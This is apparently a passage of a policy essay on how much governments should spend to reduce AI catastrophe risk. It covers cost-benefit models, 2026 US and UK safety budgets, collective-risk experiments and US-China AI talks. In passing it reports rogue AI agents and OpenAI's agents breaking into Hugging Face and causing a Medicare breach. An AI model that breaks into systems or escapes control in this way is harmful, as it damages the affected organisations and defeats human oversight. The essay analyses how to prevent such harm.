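| An American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens | 5 billion of at most 9 billion people | 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 percentage points | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today of a benefit that arrives in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

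The United States would gain by buying the whole package even if no other country contributed. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. The benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|
| None | $646 billion |
| Discount the future at 3 per cent a year instead of 7 | $945 billion |
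| Value a life at $11.8 million, the department's main figure | $1,089 billion |
| Cut the risk by 0.5 points | $3,230 billion |
| Cut the risk by 0.05 points | $323 billion |

Valuing a life at $16.5 million, the top of the department's range, would slightly more than double the answer. The estimated cut in risk could be wrong by a factor of ten, because nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, or 0.1 percentage points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The calculation doesn't use the total risk, so Ord's estimates matter only as a limit on how much risk a government could remove.

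Nearly all of the $400 billion is for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Using the same figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points (1 in 65,000). That is a very small reduction, but the calculation doesn't establish whether AI safety research would achieve it.

Whether the United States can pay alone also depends on the price. Shulman and Thornley point out that if the same 0.1-point cut cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but still worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

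### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones considers AI alone and arrives at far larger sums. Jones starts from the fact that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

If s is the share of income that people should spend on reducing the risk, his rule is

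s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He uses 1 per cent for the risk. An American life is worth about $10 million, or 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per cent.

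His full model justifies much more spending. In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only the interests of people already alive.

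Like Shulman and Thornley's result, this depends heavily on how well the money works. Jones gives a simple approximate test for spending anything at all:

effectiveness per year × years × willingness to pay > 1.

In the main case, people would pay about 0.6 of a year's income to remove all the removable risk, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

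Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs. A government has to choose one amount without knowing which run matches the real world, so the average isn't a recommendation. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones admitting that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### Who "we" are

Jones's model of what "we" should spend to reduce the risk has a single representative person who decides for everybody, so it includes no free-riding and no rival countries. He makes a good case that reducing the risk is worth a lot of money, but he doesn't show that any one state would pay for it.

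Shulman and Thornley count American gains separately, but they assume that every person on Earth is equally likely to die in a catastrophe, which in effect means that no state can protect its own people. If the United States could shield its citizens from half of the danger, the package would be worth only $323 billion to it, and it would no longer fund the package alone. Other states could therefore lose the country most likely to pay for prevention if that country found a way to protect itself.

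The same method also applies to China, which has about 1.4 billion people. A 0.1-point cut would save around 770,000 Chinese lives on average. With the same discount rate, the cut would be worth $400 billion to the Chinese government if it valued a life at roughly $1 million. The American government would have to value a life at about $4.3 million for the cut to be worth as much to it. Both countries could therefore gain enough to pay alone, which gives each some reason to wait for the other.

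### What money spent at home can't buy

A government can fund alignment research, test models and protect its own networks without anybody's permission, but it can't make a rival hold back by doing so. Shulman and Thornley write that guarding against misaligned AI probably requires cautious deployment as well as research, but the $10 billion in their budget pays only for safety and governance work. A state could offer a rival money to slow down, though a government that expects AI to make it dominant would presumably want far more than a research budget.

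A state that slows its own developers instead loses ground to competitors, and neither calculation includes that loss. If slowing down cut the risk by 0.1 points, it would be worth $646 billion to the United States on Shulman and Thornley's figures, or about 2.3 per cent of one year's GDP. But it would fail the test that the research passes if Americans lost more than that through lower income, later medical advances and a smaller lead over China. Jones takes the development of AI as given, so slowing it down isn't an option in his model. In earlier work he weighed faster growth against extinction and found that people might accept quite large risks if AI also made them live longer, which suggests that the losses from delay could be large.

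A careless developer abroad also reduces what domestic spending can achieve. If some of the removable risk comes from foreign developers whom American spending doesn't reach, Jones's model can represent this by lowering the share of the risk that money can remove, while keeping the other assumptions the same.

| Share of the removable risk that comes from abroad | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
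|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Half | 8.3% |
| Three-fifths | 5.9% |
| Four-fifths | 0% |

A state that can influence only a small part of the danger may therefore be right to spend nothing, even if the danger is as large as before. This table understates the value of research if foreign developers adopt the results.

### What governments spent in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American agency for testing advanced AI. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11 million for the 2026 fiscal year and the request for 2027 at $28 million. Safety is only part of its job, as the request lists tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats but also mentions America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations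 tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes a congressional instruction that NIST spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. In June a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| American spending | Per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million |
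| NIST's AI research and measurement, 2026 | at least $55 million |
| AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package | up to $1 billion |
| Their whole package | up to $40 billion |
| 1 per cent of GDP, which Jones's model usually justifies | about $280 billion |
| Jones's main case | about $4.4 trillion |

Britain spends more on testing, although its economy is much smaller. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Another £40 million will go to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget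 comments* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the whole security package at more than £415 million, but much of that is for biosecurity and ordinary cyber defence. Direct spending on alignment is smaller. The institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

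Both governments put far more into using AI. The American government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), which is about 450 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

The enormous gap between actual spending and Jones's figures proves less than it seems to. The CAISI and NIST budgets leave out spending by other parts of the American government, including military and intelligence work, and what AI companies spend on safety. Jones also calculates what a reduction in risk would be worth if money could buy it at the rate he assumes. He doesn't list projects that could use $280 billion a year, and there may not be enough qualified researchers to use a tenth of that. Officials could accept his method and still spend nothing if they think the risk is tiny or that research won't reduce it.

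Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year for AI is a fairer comparison, because they start from a list of measures. Even the $55 million is only about a twentieth of that. If they are right about the benefits, the United States is passing up a bargain, much as rich countries did with smallpox. Free-riding explains little of this, since Britain's £66 million a year is hardly enough for the United States to rely on.

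The AI measures are also cheap enough for a country smaller than a superpower to fund alone. Britain has about 69 million people. If it valued each life at the same $7 million, it would gain about $135 billion from a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, far less than the $400 billion cost of the full package. But it could justify spending the entire $10 billion on the AI measures if they had about a 1 in 13,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

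## How people and governments act when a catastrophe is shared

The United States and Britain spend far less on preventing an AI catastrophe than the safety of their own citizens seems to justify. Their officials may still believe the danger is real and expect it to reach their own countries. In experiments, groups often fail to prevent a loss even when every member knows the danger is real and would suffer from it.

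### Paying to avert a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game about climate change that other researchers have since adapted many times. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six players in each group started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group's target was €120, half of all its money. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money too, depending on the version of the game.

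A player with €40 can justify paying up to €36 to remove a 90 per cent risk of losing it all, €20 if the risk is 50 per cent and €4 if it is 10 per cent. An equal share of the target is €20. With a 90 per cent risk, every player therefore gains a lot if the group reaches the target, yet only about half of the groups did. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that groups that failed tended to miss the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have paid nearly the full amount and still face the risk.

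No player in this game can pay for the group alone, because each has only €40. A player who expects the others to fall short does best by paying nothing. As in the weakest-link experiments, people who all want to succeed can fail because they doubt each other.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied how players act when they don't know the threshold for disaster. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that in such experiments, groups that know the threshold can usually stay on the safe side of it, but when the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and disaster is almost guaranteed.

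Suppose a group in Milinski's game has collected €118 of the €120 target and each player has about €20 left. With a 90 per cent risk, one more payment of €2 saves every player about €18 on average, so any of them would gladly make it. If the target could instead lie anywhere between €90 and €150, the same €2 has only a 1-in-30 chance of making the difference. It is then worth about 60 cents to the player who pays it and €3.60 to the six players together, so the group should keep paying, but each player would rather leave it to someone else.

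AI looks more like the uncertain version, because nobody knows how capable it can become before people lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. Governments have begun to set their own thresholds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that South Korea and China both single out AI models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations or more. Officials can use this figure to decide which projects to watch, but there is no reason to think the danger begins exactly there. Even so, players who know a threshold exists somewhere cooperate more than players in a game without one, so a vague warning about a point of no return may still be better than none.

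### When the rich have less to fear

Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) ran the experiment most relevant to whether states can escape the harm. They gave players different amounts of money and different levels of risk. When the poorer players faced the greater risk, cooperation collapsed because the richer players, being less at risk, contributed a smaller proportion of their money.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rich players' safety affects the bargain. Three rich players have €60 each, three poor players have €20 each, and the target is still €120.

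| Most that it is worth paying | Rich player | Poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces a 90% risk | €54 | €18 |
| The rich face a 40% risk, the poor 90% | €24 | €18 |

If everyone faces the same risk, the group can use the obvious rule that each player pays half of their money, so the rich pay €30 of their €60 and the poor pay €10 of their €20. If the rich face a lower risk, they would rather risk the loss than pay €30. A deal that benefits everyone still exists, but the poor would have to pay at least €16 each and the rich at most €24. Many people would find that unfair and refuse.

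A state that can keep out most of the harm from a runaway AI system is in the position of the rich players in the experiment. It can ruin an agreement even if it isn't completely safe. But countries that rely heavily on AI may be both richer and more exposed, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same collapse in that case.

Groups are much better at avoiding a shared catastrophe when their members can talk to each other. *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* describes a version of the game in which players start with unequal amounts of money and face a 50 per cent risk. Inequality made success less likely, but communication made it dramatically more likely, and in successful groups the rich tended to make up for the inequality by paying more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* finds that communication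 works even in culturally mixed groups. It had no effect on genuine free riders, but it helped the more public-spirited players keep paying when their group had fallen behind.

### How far students resemble states

These games are worth using mainly because no better evidence exists. A researcher writing for LSE argues that there are no real-world data on alternative ways of negotiating about the climate, so researchers have to rely on theory and experiments. That is even more true of AI. But a success rate of one half among groups playing for €40 can't be used to estimate humanity's odds, and three differences between the games and AI seem important.

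In the games, the danger is beyond dispute because the experimenters announce the probability of a loss and carry it out. Governments, however, disagree about whether losing control of AI is a serious possibility. That disagreement may hinder cooperation, since Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people who were sceptical about real climate change cooperated less even in the game, where the risk didn't depend on the climate.

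The game also leaves out the temptation to win a race. A closer model of AI would let players take money out of the fund, and whoever took the most would win a large prize. People would presumably cooperate less in that game.

On the other hand, the American and Chinese governments can trade concessions on other subjects, which six strangers in a laboratory cannot.

### Warnings from Beijing, winning in Washington

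In 2026, the Chinese government has talked about AI much as one would expect from a state that thinks the harm is inescapable. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Xi Jinping warned in June of a "loss of control" and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times went further, calling the risks "inherently shared by all humanity" and arguing that no country could resolve them alone.

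Yet China has rejected calls to slow AI development. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the government sees such calls as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". That suspicion has some basis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known proposal for a slowdown in September. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wrote that slowing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should hold back China's progress, partly by continuing to restrict its purchases of advanced chips. Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook".

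China also has its own reasons to describe the risks as shared. It is behind in chips, and the Global Times commentary uses the shared danger to argue against American export controls. A government that privately thought it could protect itself might make the same claim.

American leaders talk more about winning. CBS News reports that in September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China and so threaten every American. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots".

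Cruz's remark could mean that American robots would spare Americans, in which case he thinks the harm is excludable. It could also mean that somebody will build the robots whatever the United States does, so the United States may as well build them first. Or he may have said it only because it would sound good on camera.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, has given several reasons for not restraining AI. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he said in June that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, and that every month counted because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. In September he told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily if they thought their models were so dangerous. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes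 him as adding that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement".

Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubts that anyone could check whether China complied with a treaty, which is a separate question from whether China would sign one. It argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, while the United States sees no reason to bind its own companies by treaty. It also describes superintelligence as "an existential risk should the race be lost". On that description, the catastrophe governments fear most is a rival's success, an attitude Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

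VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who disagrees with the administration and wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### The dialogue and what came of it

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks left out export controls on chips. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

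Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to continue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the November round and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

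On 17 November, before the exchange had taken place, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, where Bessent had said they would advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether this was the promised exchange, since accounts of the summit describe a conversation between the presidents and mention no separate session of officials.

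The meeting produced two spoken understandings. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times saw no major breakthrough in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

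Neither understanding requires a developer to do anything differently. Keeping people involved in military decisions could prevent a mistaken attack, but it wouldn't stop a company from losing control of a civilian system. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

The incident channel may be more useful, because an alert can give the other country time to protect itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for an alert is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He adds that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government may have nothing to pass on. A hotline between governments would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach any sooner.

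Bessent has also said he expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). A government that felt completely safe from Chinese accidents would have little selfish reason to help China test its models.

### Why governments don't slow down

Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit are the best evidence that an American official thinks the harm is excludable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that he called American AI companies "our shield against SI" and said their lead was the best protection against foreign AI. But he was talking about foreign AI and attacks by foreign actors. Better AI may help defend American networks against Chinese hackers, but a lead over China gives no protection if a leading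 American company loses control of its own system.

Other explanations fit the record just as well. Officials may doubt the danger, as Sacks did in June. They may want mutual restraint but suspect the other side of planning to cheat. Or they may be certain that the rival will race, in which case the shared harm doesn't affect their decision, as in Tan's model. Public statements can't show which explanation is right, but how governments react to new circumstances might.

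| Why a government doesn't slow down | If the danger proves greater than it thought | If its rival accepts inspection |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks it can keep the harm out | Spends more on its own defences | Still sees no need to slow down |
| It doubts the danger | Starts to take precautions | Still sees no need to slow down |
| It suspects that its rival will cheat | Becomes readier to risk a pause | Slows down too |
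| It is certain that its rival will race | Keeps racing | Slows down too |

The last two rows assume the government fears a catastrophe more than it wants the prize. If it doesn't, it will keep racing even if its rival has verifiably stopped.

The incidents of summer 2026 were a weak test of how governments react to worse news. The American government proposed the alert system about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it continued to oppose strong regulation. At the Shenzhen summit Trump called AI "almost completely good", but said "we have to watch it". This response could come from someone who doubts the danger and is taking a small precaution, or from someone who believes in it but won't give up a lead. Nobody has tried the other test, because neither government has offered to let the other inspect its leading laboratories.

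Wang told CBS News that the American government considers AI risky but puts competition first when it thinks about China, so she doesn't think disbelief in the risk explains its policy. The Chinese position, if taken at face value, similarly shows that a government can call the harm inescapable and still refuse to slow down. Distrust or the incentives of a race would explain that refusal better than a belief that a country can protect itself from the harm.

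Budgets and contingency plans would show more reliably than speeches whether a government thinks it can keep the harm out. A government that does would probably buy backup systems and repair its software, and care little about how safely foreign companies work. One that considers the harm inescapable would probably want to share safety methods even with a rival, unless those methods also made the rival's AI more powerful. Internal threat assessments would show whether officials have considered a loss of control that begins abroad.

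Surveys could also help if they asked people whether their own country could protect itself. Global Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that 93 per cent of chief executives polled at a Yale event in September considered AI safety threats real. This is evidence against disbelief in the threats, at least among American executives, but it doesn't show whether they think the United States could protect itself.

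A better survey would ask officials to imagine that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI system, and to estimate the damage at home with and without the best available defences. If their estimates fell close to zero with those defences, they would consider the harm excludable. Half of the officials, chosen at random, could answer the same questions about an American company. If this half expected much less damage, the officials would be worried about China rather than the loss of control.
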